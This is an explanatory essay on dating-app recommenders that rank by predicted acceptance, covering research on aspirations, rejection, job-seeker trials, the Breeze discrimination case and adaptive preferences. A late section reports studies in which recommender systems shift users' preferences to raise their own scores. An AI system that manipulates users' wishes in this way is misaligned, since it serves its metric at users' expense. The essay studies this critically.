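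Good advice can correct undermatching for some pupils, but not for all of them at once, because places are limited. In the 2024–25 data, 4,982 pupils were eligible for at least one of the 15 programmes, and 42 of them got a place. Chiang and colleagues estimate that at most 873 could have done so without displacing other applicants with a High chance. Some of those extra places would have been taken from applicants with lower chances.

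### Which mistake people are making

Information about chances can both raise and lower aspirations within the same group of people. Christine Mulhern's *Changing College Choices with Personalized Admissions Information at Scale* (2021) studied Naviance, college-planning software used in many American high schools. Its charts plot the grades and test scores of earlier applicants from the same school and mark who got in. The software showed a college's chart only if a minimum number of pupils from the school had applied there before, so Mulhern could compare colleges just above and just below that minimum.

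Students were more likely to apply to a college when they could see its chart, especially if the chart suggested a good chance of admission. Disadvantaged students responded most, and charts for colleges in their own state made them more likely to attend a four-year college. But the charts deterred some students from selective colleges. They showed the average grades and scores of admitted students, and a student could easily mistake these averages for minimum requirements, although many admitted students fall below them.

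In Chile the more common mistake was overconfidence. Felipe Arteaga, Adam Kapor and colleagues found in *Smart Matching Platforms and Heterogeneous Beliefs in Centralized School Choice* (2022) that families underestimated their risk of getting no place, and so stopped looking for schools too soon. In Chile and in New Haven, Connecticut, the researchers warned applicants whose lists of schools put them at risk of this. About 22 per cent responded by adding schools. Those who did cut their risk by 58 per cent and enrolled at schools that did more to raise test scores.

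These families did not have to give up their first choices. Under deferred acceptance, an applicant who learns that a favourite school is unlikely to admit them can keep it at the top of their list and add safer schools below, which improves their fallback without lowering their aspiration. On a dating app, where each refusal leaves users worse off, learning that someone is unlikely to accept them gives them more reason to stop trying.

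A later Chilean tool, by Tomás Larroucau and colleagues (2024), advises applicants who aim too low as well as those who aim too high. According to Chiang and colleagues, it sends applicants who are very likely to get into their first choice a message suggesting that they consider listing a more competitive programme above it.

None of the dating trials gave users a personal estimate of this kind. Everyone who sees a popular person's stars or request count gets the same information, including users who already underrate their chances. A heart on an admirer's profile is personal, but it can correct only underestimates. To correct both underestimates and overestimates, a dating app would have to tell some users that a person they had ruled out would probably say yes, and others that the people they keep approaching almost never do.

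## Whether wishes themselves change: laboratory, survey and job-search studies

Likes and applications can't show whether people still want what they have stopped pursuing. A few psychologists and economists have measured aspirations more directly, by asking people what they hope for in a partner, or what pay they would accept, after an experience that might have changed their answer.

### What rejection does to standards

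Most of the psychological work starts from sociometer theory, which Mark Leary and colleagues put forward in the 1990s. They regard self-esteem as a gauge of how well other people accept us. In 2001 Lee Kirkpatrick and Bruce Ellis proposed that people have a separate gauge for each kind of relationship. The dating gauge would rise with acceptance and fall with rejection, and people would use it to judge how desirable a partner they could realistically pursue.

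Kavanagh, Robins and Ellis (2010) reported two experiments in *The Mating Sociometer*, with 80 and 108 participants. Attractive members of the opposite sex, who were working with the researchers, either accepted or rejected each participant. Being accepted or rejected changed participants' aspirations for a partner, but not how high they aimed in same-sex friendships. Changes in self-esteem accounted for the effect on partner aspirations.

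Comparing only accepted with rejected people can't show which experience made the difference. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Heterosexual Rejection and Mate Choice*, therefore added a control group. They had 60 single Chinese students talk to each other in pairs for three minutes at a time, then told some that only one person wanted to see them again and others that seven people did. The control group heard that a technical error had delayed the count. Rejected students scored lower than both other groups on a scale of "mate expectation", while accepted students scored no higher than the control group. The figures imply a gap of roughly 1 to 1.5 standard deviations, which is large but imprecise with 20 students in each group. (The paper also prints gaps several times larger, which don't fit its other figures.)

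The scale is a bigger problem. Students answered five questions about the person they liked most, including whether they could successfully date that person and how likely that person was to be interested in them. Answers to those two questions are guesses about acceptance, so a student's score could fall even if they wanted the person as much as before. Zhang and colleagues took the scale from the 2010 study, so the same doubt applies to the earlier result. Rejected students also became less willing to get to know people they had not met, which looks more like withdrawing from dating than settling for less.

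An experiment by Simon Reeve, Kristine Kelly and Lisa Welling came closer to measuring standards. Dolan (2017) reports in *Rejection has a 'direct and fast' influence on what we desire* that 66 female students created dating profiles and were either told that men had rated them very low or very high, or given no feedback. The ratings were invented. Women who believed they had been rated low placed less importance on a hypothetical partner's looks and shared interests than the other women did.

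But rejection doesn't always make people more accommodating. In experiments by Geoff MacDonald's group, reported in PsyPost's *Rethinking the rebound* (2015), women rejected by an attractive man distanced themselves from a less attractive man who accepted them. The researchers hadn't expected this, but found it again when they repeated the study.

All these experiments measured people's reactions immediately, but Nicolyn Charlot, Rhonda Balzarini and Lorne Campbell surveyed single people monthly for six months, as Dolan (2020) reports in *Study finds rejected advances — but not accepted ones — influence our romantic standards*. Among the 208 who stayed single throughout, those who reported more rejections came to describe a less impressive ideal partner, grew more willing to compromise and thought less of their own appeal. Acceptances made no difference. This is the best evidence that ideals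 themselves can fall over months, but the researchers didn't assign rejections at random, so people who were losing confidence for other reasons may have both approached others less successfully and lowered their standards. The analysis also left out everyone who found a partner.

If rejection lowers standards and acceptance does little to raise them, ranking by predicted acceptance could keep users' standards from falling. In the earlier example, 100 showings of X lead to 57 unanswered likes and 100 showings of Y lead to 18, so an app that shows Y instead of X spares its users more than two-thirds of those disappointments. Rejection may have a weaker effect on an app than in the laboratory, because silence is less pointed than a refusal from someone in the room. Users might also take a feed of less popular people as a judgement on their own appeal, which could have the same effect as a rejection.

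Acceptance may matter more when it comes as a surprise. In a 2013 study of messages on OkCupid, the sociologist Kevin Lewis found that users who answered a message from someone of another race later started more interracial conversations than they otherwise would have, though the effect was short-lived. Lewis suspected that many users had avoided people of other races partly because they assumed those people wouldn't be interested. If so, the message corrected a belief about acceptance, as hearts on admirers' profiles did in the North American trial, and users may already have liked the people they now approached.

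### Growing choosier from one profile to the next

Looking through profiles can also change how people choose, even if nobody rejects them. Pronk and Denissen, in *A Rejection Mind-Set* (2020), asked heterosexual single people aged 18 to 30 to accept or reject photos one at a time:

| Participants | Photos | Change in the chance of accepting, first to last |
|---|---|---|
| 315 online workers | 45 or 90 hypothetical partners | Fell by 29% |
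| 158 people, mostly Dutch students | 40 or 45 people they could really match with | Fell by 29% |
| 305 online workers | 50 hypothetical partners | Fell by 29% for women; no clear change for men |

In the study with real matches, a woman's chance of a match also fell by 70 per cent between the first photo and the last, while men's chances did not clearly change.

These people became harder to please and more pessimistic about getting matches, rather than content with less. In the last study, participants answered questions after every ten photos. They grew less satisfied with the photos, although the researchers had made the sets about equally attractive. They also came to expect fewer matches, even though they had received no replies that could have discouraged them. Together, these two changes accounted statistically for the increase in rejections.

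Pronk and Denissen describe the result as choice overload, but their own comparisons count against a simple version of that idea. People who saw 90 photos did not accept a smaller share than people who saw 45. Once the researchers accounted for how many photos someone had already rejected, seeing more photos no longer made people more likely to reject the next one. If rejecting people makes users choosier, a product ranking could make this happen faster, since users in the example reject 70 of every 100 people like Y but only 40 of every 100 like X. However, someone in a dismissive mood will also tend to reject one photo after another, and the studies can't fully separate the two explanations. They also covered only a single sitting, so they don't show whether people were still choosier the next day.

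*Re-examining relational pursuit and mate selection in online dating* (2026) also questions the choice-overload account, arguing that daters do more than compare potential partners' value. The fall in expected matches supports this objection, because daters who have become pessimistic may reject people they would still like to meet.

### Goals drawn from the people one can see

Economists have a different explanation of how exposure could change ambitions. In 2006 Debraj Ray argued that people draw their goals from an "aspirations window", the people whose lives they regard as comparable to their own. In his account, effort depends on the gap between a person's present position and the goal. People have little to strive for if everyone in the window lives much as they do, and striving seems pointless if the only better-off people are very far ahead. Effort is greatest when the goal is moderately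 ahead of the person's present position and still attainable. In 2017 Garance Genicot and Ray developed the idea into a model in which parents decide how much to invest in their children, with aspirations that depend on the incomes around them.

A small example shows why effort rises and then falls. Suppose each step up is worth 1 to a person, climbing *x* steps costs *x*²/2, and reaching the goal brings an extra satisfaction of 2. The person then does best as follows:

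| Distance to the goal | Steps worth climbing | Satisfaction after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 |

Without a goal, the person would climb one step, so a goal one step away changes nothing. A goal more than three steps away takes more effort to reach than it is worth, so the person gives up on it and still climbs only one step. In this example, the person with the nearest goal is the most satisfied but makes no extra effort.

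A recommender could raise or lower users' goals. A feed of people who are nearly certain to accept would give users little reason to write a better message, improve their profile or hold out for someone they like more, while a feed of only the most sought-after people would discourage them. Under the theory, the best feed would be a mixture that includes people somewhat more sought-after than the user's usual matches. Users of the American site already aimed at roughly that level.

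But Ray's window contains a person's peers and their achievements, whereas a dating feed contains possible partners. A closer equivalent would be to show users whom people like them had ended up with. Users can already see this from their friends' partners, whom an app doesn't control. Effort also raises someone's standing with possible partners less reliably than saving raises wealth. The best-known evidence that role models matter comes from a policy experiment in India, in which Lori Beaman and colleagues (2012) found that having women as village leaders raised girls' aspirations and educational attainment.

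A newer model gives a different account of unattainable examples. Ye (2026), in *Aspiration-Weighted Influence*, considers a person who partly imitates an influencer but can't afford everything the influencer displays. If the person would copy the influencer half the time and tries again whenever the copied choice is out of reach, the influencer's weight in the final choice is

0.5*s*/(0.5 + 0.5*s*)

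where *s* is the share of what the influencer displays that the person could have. The weight is 50 per cent if everything is attainable, 33 per cent if half is, and 9 per cent if a tenth is. In this model, unattainable examples neither inspire nor discourage. They only dilute the influence of the rest. If the same were true of dating, a feed of likely acceptances would have more influence on which attainable person a user picks than a feed of stars would. Ye holds the person's own tastes fixed throughout, so even strong influence on their choices would not mean that their wishes had changed.

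### Encouraging pessimistic job seekers to aim higher

The most direct test of these ideas is a large French trial that tried to raise people's aspirations, reported in *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (Crépon, Frot and Gaillac, 2026). In October 2023 the researchers worked with France Travail, the public employment service, to survey 52,465 people who were looking for work. Using earlier surveys, they trained a model to predict how far each person's expectations would differ from what happened, and classed 17,073 people as pessimists. On average, the pessimists in the control group put their chance of finding a job within three months at 15.8 per cent, and 18.8 per cent found one. The others put their chance at 59 per cent, and 31 per cent found one. The pessimists were only slightly too pessimistic on average, but they searched less and would accept slightly lower pay.

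The researchers randomly assigned a fifth of the pessimists to a control group. The rest received either suggestions of other occupations, like those in earlier trials, or a message meant to raise their aspirations. In the message, France Travail told people that searching works, that half of job seekers spend at least 10 hours a week on it, and that more effort would let them concentrate on better-paid jobs. If someone's minimum acceptable wage was below the median for their occupation and region, the message also included that median as a wage to aim for. The researchers left it out for people already above the median because they feared it might discourage them.

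About a month after the first survey, roughly a quarter of participants answered a second one. The table shows the effect of the message on the pessimists:

| Outcome | Control group | Effect of the message |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly hours of search | 12.1 | +0.9 |
| Weekly hours, people who had searched for less than 10 | 8.2 | +1.6 |
| Lowest acceptable monthly wage | €2,034 | +1.9% |
| Lowest acceptable wage, people below the median | €1,853 | +2.4% |
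| Lowest acceptable wage, people above the median | €2,172 | +1.6% (could be chance) |

The lowest wage people would accept, which is an aspiration level in the sense used here, rose by about €39 a month. Employment records suggest that their behavior changed too. Pessimists below the median sent about as many applications as before, but these were 11.5 percentage points more likely to be for jobs that paid at least their original minimum.

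Aiming higher didn't appear to make them less likely to find work. Over the following year, the message raised the share of pessimists who found a job by 2.2 percentage points, from 40.7 per cent. Among people below the median who found work, the share earning at least their original minimum rose by 5.3 points, though that estimate is less certain. Suggesting other occupations raised employment by a similar amount, 1.8 points, but the jobs were somewhat less likely to be permanent. By contrast, in a German trial that Crépon and colleagues cite, information about wages raised the lowest pay people would accept but slowed their return to work.

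Crépon and colleagues argue that the message changed people's reference points rather than their beliefs about the labour market. People's estimates of what jobs pay and how likely they were to get offers hardly changed. The researchers also note that the lowest wage people would accept rose clearly only among those below the median, as they would expect if people were trying to catch up with their peers.

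The second argument is weak. The increases of 2.4 and 1.6 per cent do not differ significantly (*p* = 0.65), and only people below the median saw the wage figure. The researchers also tried three wordings, and the one that emphasised what other job seekers do had no detectable effect on the minimum wage. If people take their goals from their peers, that wording should have worked well. The evidence on effort is better, because the extra hours came from people below the 10-hour benchmark, and the difference from those above it is statistically significant.

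The trial also tested only attainable goals. In the researchers' model, a higher benchmark always increases the effort of anyone below it, so the model leaves out the discouragement that Ray predicted for distant goals. The trial shows that an official message can raise what people ask for within weeks, but not that the change lasts. Crépon and colleagues warn that people may need repeated messages.

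### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have randomly assigned people to a ranking based on predicted acceptance and then measured their aspirations over several months. The nearest ones each lack part of that design:

| Study | What varied at random | Duration | Measure of aspirations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and Zhang's dating lists | Whom the site recommended | One week | Indirect, through users' own searches |
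| Zhang and colleagues | Staged acceptance or rejection | One session | Mixed with expected acceptance |
| Charlot's survey | Nothing | Six months | Ideal partner |
| Crépon and colleagues | A message about effort and wages | About a month | Lowest acceptable wage |

A dating company could combine their strengths in one trial:

1. For six months, randomly give users one of three feeds. One ranks people by the product, another ranks them by the user's own liking, and the third is the product feed plus a gallery of popular members whom users can look at but not approach.
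2. At the start and after one, three and six months, show users a standard set of profiles from outside their feed. Ask whom they would choose if everyone were certain to say yes, and what they would require at a minimum. Separately, ask how likely they think each person would be to accept them.
3. Then give everyone the same feed, and ask the same questions three months later.
4. Survey everyone who started, including people who left the app or found a partner.

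Ranking by the product both hides popular people and reduces rejections, and these could have opposite effects on users' ambitions. The gallery separates these effects by showing popular people whom users can't approach, which changes what users see without adding rejections. To make the choice in the second step real, the company could ask some of the people profiled to agree in advance to meet whichever participant chooses them.

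If users of the product feed choose people like Y even when X is certain to accept, and still do three months after the feeds become the same, they have become less ambitious. If they choose X but think X would refuse them, the feed has changed their beliefs about who would accept them. If they end up with higher standards than users of the other feeds, having fewer rejections has probably protected their confidence.

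A study needs to include people who leave, because the ranking affects who finds a partner. Comparing only those who stay single, as Charlot's survey does, could show a difference in standards even if nobody's standards had changed.

The trial would have to be large, but it would be feasible. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two feeds, the company would need about 1,570 answers from each group. If only a quarter of users replied, as in France, it would have to survey about 6,300 users per feed. Randomising whole cities would also capture the effects of competition between users, but people in the same city tend to resemble each other, so each answer would add less information. If differences between cities accounted for 1 per cent of the variation and 200 people answered in each city, the company would need about three times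 as many answers, or about 24 cities per feed.

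## Whether this is a failure of value alignment: the argument and its objections

An AI system is value-aligned if what it works towards matches what the people it serves care about. Critics argue that dating recommenders fail this test. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) makes the complaint in broad terms: by choosing who appears, the recommender restricts what users can do in one of the most important decisions of their lives. Its example is Tinder's practice of rating users and suggesting others with a similar rating, but Tinder says it no longer relies on its old rating. Users of a swiping app can also keep going until they reach people low in the ranking. A more careful version of the argument has four premises:

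1. The system ranks people to maximise acceptances.
2. Users care about something else as well, above all how much they would value the person who accepts.
3. The difference harms users or changes what they want.
4. Engineers could build a system with a better objective.

### How well the evidence supports each premise

The first premise needs correcting, because the rankings in the CoupLink and Houston trials also take the user's own taste into account, so they maximise matches rather than acceptances. Tinder, Hinge and Bumble don't publish enough to show whether their rankings do the same.

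The second premise has the best support. In search theory, ranking by acceptance alone is provably not optimal. In the second French experiment, job seekers preferred jobs they were likely to apply for over those they were likely to get.

The third premise makes two claims, one about harm and one about users' wishes. Whether users are harmed depends on how much more they would value the matches they miss than the ones they get, which none of the dating trials measured. No study has directly tested the claim about wishes. The French message to pessimistic job seekers shows that an institution can change aspirations within a month, but that message raised aspirations rather than lowering them.

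The French job trial gives some support to the fourth premise, since its combined list came close to the best one possible. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes another approach, in which a model identifies the values that posts express and re-ranks each feed by the values its user reports in a questionnaire. Dating is harder, because a profile reveals little about what a relationship would be like. Asking people what they want may not be enough, since the French list based on stated criteria did much worse.

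Even if all four premises hold, they could describe any of three faults:

- **A poor stand-in for the user's good.** The system counts matches, which leave out how much each one is worth. The proof from search theory and the French ratings are evidence of this.
- **Harm to other users.** Advice that suits one person can crowd or exclude others, as in the Danish job trial. This can happen even if the system knows everyone's tastes perfectly.
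- **Influence on preferences.** The system changes the wishes by which its users later judge it. The studies of rejection and aspiration suggest that this is possible.

### Breeze and inherited racial preferences

Harm to other users is most serious when it follows ethnic lines. If members of one group seldom reply to members of another, a model trained on replies will learn the pattern and show the two groups to each other less often. This can happen even if the model has no data on users' ethnicity.

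The Dutch app Breeze suspected that this was happening on its service. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) reports that Breeze has about 30,000 active users a month and shows each of them only a handful of profiles a day. The app has no chat, and two people who like each other arrange a date and pay Breeze for it. After some users said in a survey that they saw too little ethnic diversity, Breeze checked its system and concluded that it probably showed dark-skinned users less often than light-skinned ones. Thomas Crul, a data analyst at the company, suspected that the algorithm "reinforces human prejudices", according to Global Dating Insights' *Breeze Looks to Fix its Discriminatory AI*.

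Breeze asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it could correct the algorithm. The Institute replied in September 2023 that it had to. The algorithm used profile texts and likes but had no access to photos, so the Institute found no direct discrimination. It did find indirect discrimination, in which a practice that looks neutral puts an ethnic group at a disadvantage. The Institute said that users may have ethnic preferences about whom they date, but the company may not amplify them. It said that correcting the algorithm would not count as positive discrimination, because it would give dark-skinned users a more equal position rather than a privileged one.

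The decision is advisory, and the Institute accepted Breeze's suspicion without statistical evidence. It also left open whether Breeze had broken the law. Indirect discrimination can be legal if it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim, and de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius think Breeze might have been able to show this. The case is therefore stronger evidence that discrimination law applies to dating algorithms than that Breeze's algorithm discriminated.

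A small example shows how a ranking can amplify preferences. Suppose an app has one place to fill, and showing a light-skinned candidate leads to a match with probability 0.20 and showing a dark-skinned candidate with probability 0.18:

| Rule | Light-skinned candidate's share of showings | Dark-skinned candidate's share | Matches per 100 showings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always show the likelier match | 100% | 0% | 20.0 |
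| Show each in proportion to the chance of a match | 53% | 47% | 19.1 |
| Show both equally often | 50% | 50% | 19.0 |

The first rule turns a 10% difference in the chance of a match into total exclusion. Equal exposure, which computer scientists call demographic parity, loses only one match in 20 here, but would lose one in four if the second probability were 0.10. Proportional exposure treats popularity as merit. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius doubt that this suits dating, because it implies that some ethnic groups deserve more attention than others. The Institute didn't make clear whether an app may reproduce its users' preferences as long as it doesn't amplify them.

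A company may also struggle to measure the problem, because European privacy law generally bans the use of data on ethnicity. Users can consent to its use, but those who do may not be typical. The EU's AI Act lets developers use such data to correct bias in high-risk systems, but that category doesn't include dating apps. Even where measurement is legal, fairness measures alone can neither prove nor prevent discrimination, according to *Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (2026), a summary of research for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens).

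Exclusion may also preserve the preferences that caused it. An app that never introduces people of different ethnic groups gives them no chance to discover that they misjudged each other. Some OkCupid users seem to have discovered this after answering a message from someone of another race.

### A dater who has become content

Suppose Lena joins an app hoping to meet someone like X. For a year the app shows her mostly people like Y. Several of them like her back, and she is now happy with one of them and no longer wishes for someone like X. The app may have helped her to be realistic, or it may have led her to lower her hopes needlessly.

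Philosophers call such cases adaptive preferences. Jon Elster's central example, in *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016), is the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If we judge outcomes only by whether they satisfy wants, the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion can't justify keeping them from him. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster holds that this change happens unconsciously, to relieve the discomfort of wanting something unattainable. Deliberately deciding to want something else is a different process.

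Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum were more concerned with deprivation. People with few opportunities may learn to expect little and then report that they are satisfied, which hides how badly off they are. Nussbaum applied the idea to women in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001). On this view, what Lena missed matters, as well as how her wishes changed. Nobody owes her a relationship with X, so missing one is hardly a deprivation. Her case would be more troubling if the app had hidden X because people of X's ethnic group seldom reply to people of hers.

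Breakey points out in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few writers reject adapted preferences altogether. Elster opens his chapter with the prayer for serenity to accept what we can't change, courage to change what we can, and wisdom to know the difference. For Lena, knowing the difference depends partly on the app's predictions. If the app underestimated X's interest, she has adapted to its mistake rather than to the fact that X would have refused her.

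Lena's happiness doesn't settle the question, because she might have grown just as fond of X. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their earlier preferences were weak or uncertain. A better test would be to tell her that X would say yes and see whether she still preferred Y. If she still preferred Y because she had learned that she enjoys the company of people like Y, the app would have helped her. If the news ended her low opinion of X, that opinion was sour grapes.

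*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) suggests also testing whether people endorse their desires on reflection and understand why they have them. Brown thinks recommenders can help by prompting users to question who they are. Lena may have realised that she was pursuing status. But an unexplained feed can also mislead, and she may have concluded that only people like Y could ever like her. An explanation of why the app chose them would help her tell whether she had learned something about herself or been misled. Kanwal and Tran also want people to endorse changes in their preferences, but Lena would now be judging the change with preferences it had already altered.

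### Systems that gain from changing what users want

A recommender may have an incentive to cause such changes even if nobody intended it to. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, so a system can improve its results by moving users towards them. If Lena's chance of liking people like Y rose from 0.3 to 0.6, 100 showings would bring her 24 matches instead of 12. Showing her 100 people like X would bring only 5, even if she liked them all. A system trained to maximise her matches over a year would therefore do better by shifting her taste towards Y. CoupLink's ranking looks only about a week ahead, which weakens this incentive, but short-sighted systems can still change tastes as a side effect.

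Carroll's team demonstrated the problem with simulated users, who gradually adopted preferences that suited what they expected to see. The researchers compared a short-sighted recommender with one trained for long-run engagement. They also trained a long-run version that earned credit for choices users would have valued under two other sets of preferences: the ones they started with, and the ones they would have developed if they had seen random recommendations. The scores show how much users valued what they chose:

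| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences formed under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with the extra credit | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-run system scored highest on the preferences it had helped to create and lowest on the other two. Correcting this reduced the score on current preferences by about 30 per cent. The researchers built the simulation so that users would adapt and the system could benefit, so the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens to real people. A dating company could find out more by showing some users profiles in random order and comparing how their tastes develop with how other users' tastes do.

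Even with perfect data, someone would have to decide which of a person's preferences count. Suppose Lena at first values a match with X at 6 and a match with Y at 1, and by the end of the year values each at 2. Her two possible feeds then compare as follows:

| Judged by | Feed of people like Y (12 matches) | Feed of people like X (3 matches) |
|---|---|---|
| Her wishes at the start | 12 | 18 |
| Her wishes after the change | 24 | 6 |

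*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines eight ways to make this decision and finds flaws in all of them. Judging by a person's final wishes leaves the system free to change those wishes. Judging by the initial wishes can trap people in preferences they would have had good reason to give up. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly warns that systems tied to a user's past preferences become less aligned as the user changes.

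A natural compromise is to judge each match by what Lena wants at the time. If her wishes change halfway through the 12 matches, the first six are worth 1 each and the other six are worth 2 each, for a total of 18. If they change after three matches, the total is 21, so the system scores higher the sooner it changes her wishes.

Under the most cautious of the eight standards, a system is acceptable only if no version of the person would be better off without it. If Lena would otherwise have had one match with someone like Y, both feeds pass, so the standard doesn't help her choose between them. In other cases, only doing nothing passes. The standard is a reasonable safeguard, but a dating company can't use it to decide how ambitious its users ought to be.

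### What can be said for ranking by acceptance

People join dating apps to meet someone, and a ranking that ignores acceptance leaves many of them without a reply. Sekiya and colleagues report that CoupLink counts a user's chance of getting at least one match among its most important measures, because it strongly affects whether users are satisfied and stay. This is a strong argument against ranking only by the user's own liking, but a weaker one for ranking everyone by the product, because a tenth match matters less than a first. A user who already has several matches also has a fallback, and so more reason to try for X.

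Rejection also hurts. If it lowers people's ideals, as the six-month survey of single people suggests, a feed of people like Y might leave Lena with higher standards than a feed of people like X. The influence would then run in the opposite direction from the one the critics claim. However, people differ in how much they mind rejection, and poor odds hardly deterred men on the Boston and San Diego site.

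The people being approached have interests too. Women in CoupLink's simulation received fewer likes once the ranking took their likely answers into account. None of the trials measured how unpleasant unwanted approaches are, but receiving fewer of them could be a considerable relief for someone who gets a message every half hour. But the filter will also sometimes hide a person the receiver would have liked.

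If hundreds of users want X, no ranking can satisfy them all, and favoring the users X is likely to accept at least respects X's own tastes. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) finds, with simulated users, that the advice that is best for the group may not be best for the person who receives it. It calls such advice "manipulative" if the system gives it knowingly. That word seems fair for an app that presents its recommendations as the people a user would like most, but too harsh for one that tells users it is sharing out attention.

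A company's interest in revenue may explain more than any of this. Hinge, for example, sells extra Roses, which let users pursue more reach options. A company that depends on subscriptions may lose two customers when a couple forms, whereas Breeze earns money from dates and so has a direct reason to favour pairs who will both say yes. Carroll and colleagues warn that commercial incentives are often at odds with users' well-being. Where these incentives determine the ranking, the argument's first premise is wrong about the objective, and a better model of acceptance won't solve the problem. Outsiders can't tell how often this happens, because companies don't publish how they weigh matches against revenue.

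### Which remedy suits which fault

Most of the proposed remedies address one fault and leave the others alone or make them worse:

| Remedy | Fault it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A reach setting chosen by the user | Poor stand-in | Crowds popular people if many users choose it |
| Mixed lists | Poor stand-in | More likes go unanswered |
| Exposure caps | Harm to other users | Can hide reach options |
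| Disclosure | Influence on preferences | Poor odds may discourage people |
| Delayed surveys of satisfaction | Poor stand-in | The feed may have shaped the answers |

A reach setting could be a slider. The app would rank candidates by *p* × *q*<sup>*s*</sup>, and the user would choose *s*. Setting *s* to 1 gives the usual product, while 0 ranks candidates only by how much the user likes them. In the original example, X overtakes Y once *s* falls below one-third. Kleinerman's team instead inferred the balance from past behaviour, which could lock in the caution of someone who had underrated their chances. Since people change, the app should ask users to choose again from time to time.

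An app can mix the list without requiring a decision from the user. If it gave 10 of every 100 places to people like X and the rest to people like Y, expected matches would fall from 12 to 11.1. The user would see some reach options, and the app would get answers it could use to correct its predictions.

Caps tend to exclude the users whom a popular person is unlikely to accept, so an app could reserve part of each cap for them. If X had a cap of 1.5 expected matches a day, reserving a tenth of it would let the app show X to five users a day like the one in the example, since each showing adds only 0.03 expected matches.

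De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius discuss a way to address the problem at Breeze without using data on ethnicity. If the app shows each person to everyone it recommends to them, and gives every active user a fixed number of recommendations, then every active user's profile is shown at least that many times. They caution that researchers still need to test how well this works for less popular users. Some barriers are unrelated to the algorithm. Breeze used to arrange dates only in bars, which may have put off some Muslims, and it now also lets couples choose where to meet.

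The app could help Lena avoid mistaking her feed for the whole market by telling her that it chose the people in it partly because they were likely to like her back. It could also offer a second view ranked by her taste alone. A general explanation is safer than labelling individuals, since stars and "busy" labels led some users to avoid popular people.

A survey some weeks after a date could show which matches were worthwhile. With one, CoupLink might have noticed sooner the very responsive women who liked men back but rarely went on to talk to them. A survey can't detect influence on preferences by itself, because people whose wishes have changed may sincerely approve of the result. Detecting that influence would require comparing users with different feeds.

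Any of these changes could also have delayed effects, because the recommender learns from how users respond. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment in which a campaign meant to promote social good made a platform more engaging, and the effect outlasted the campaign. Similarly, a month of mixed lists would give a dating app new likes to learn from, and these could change its ordinary rankings after the month ended.
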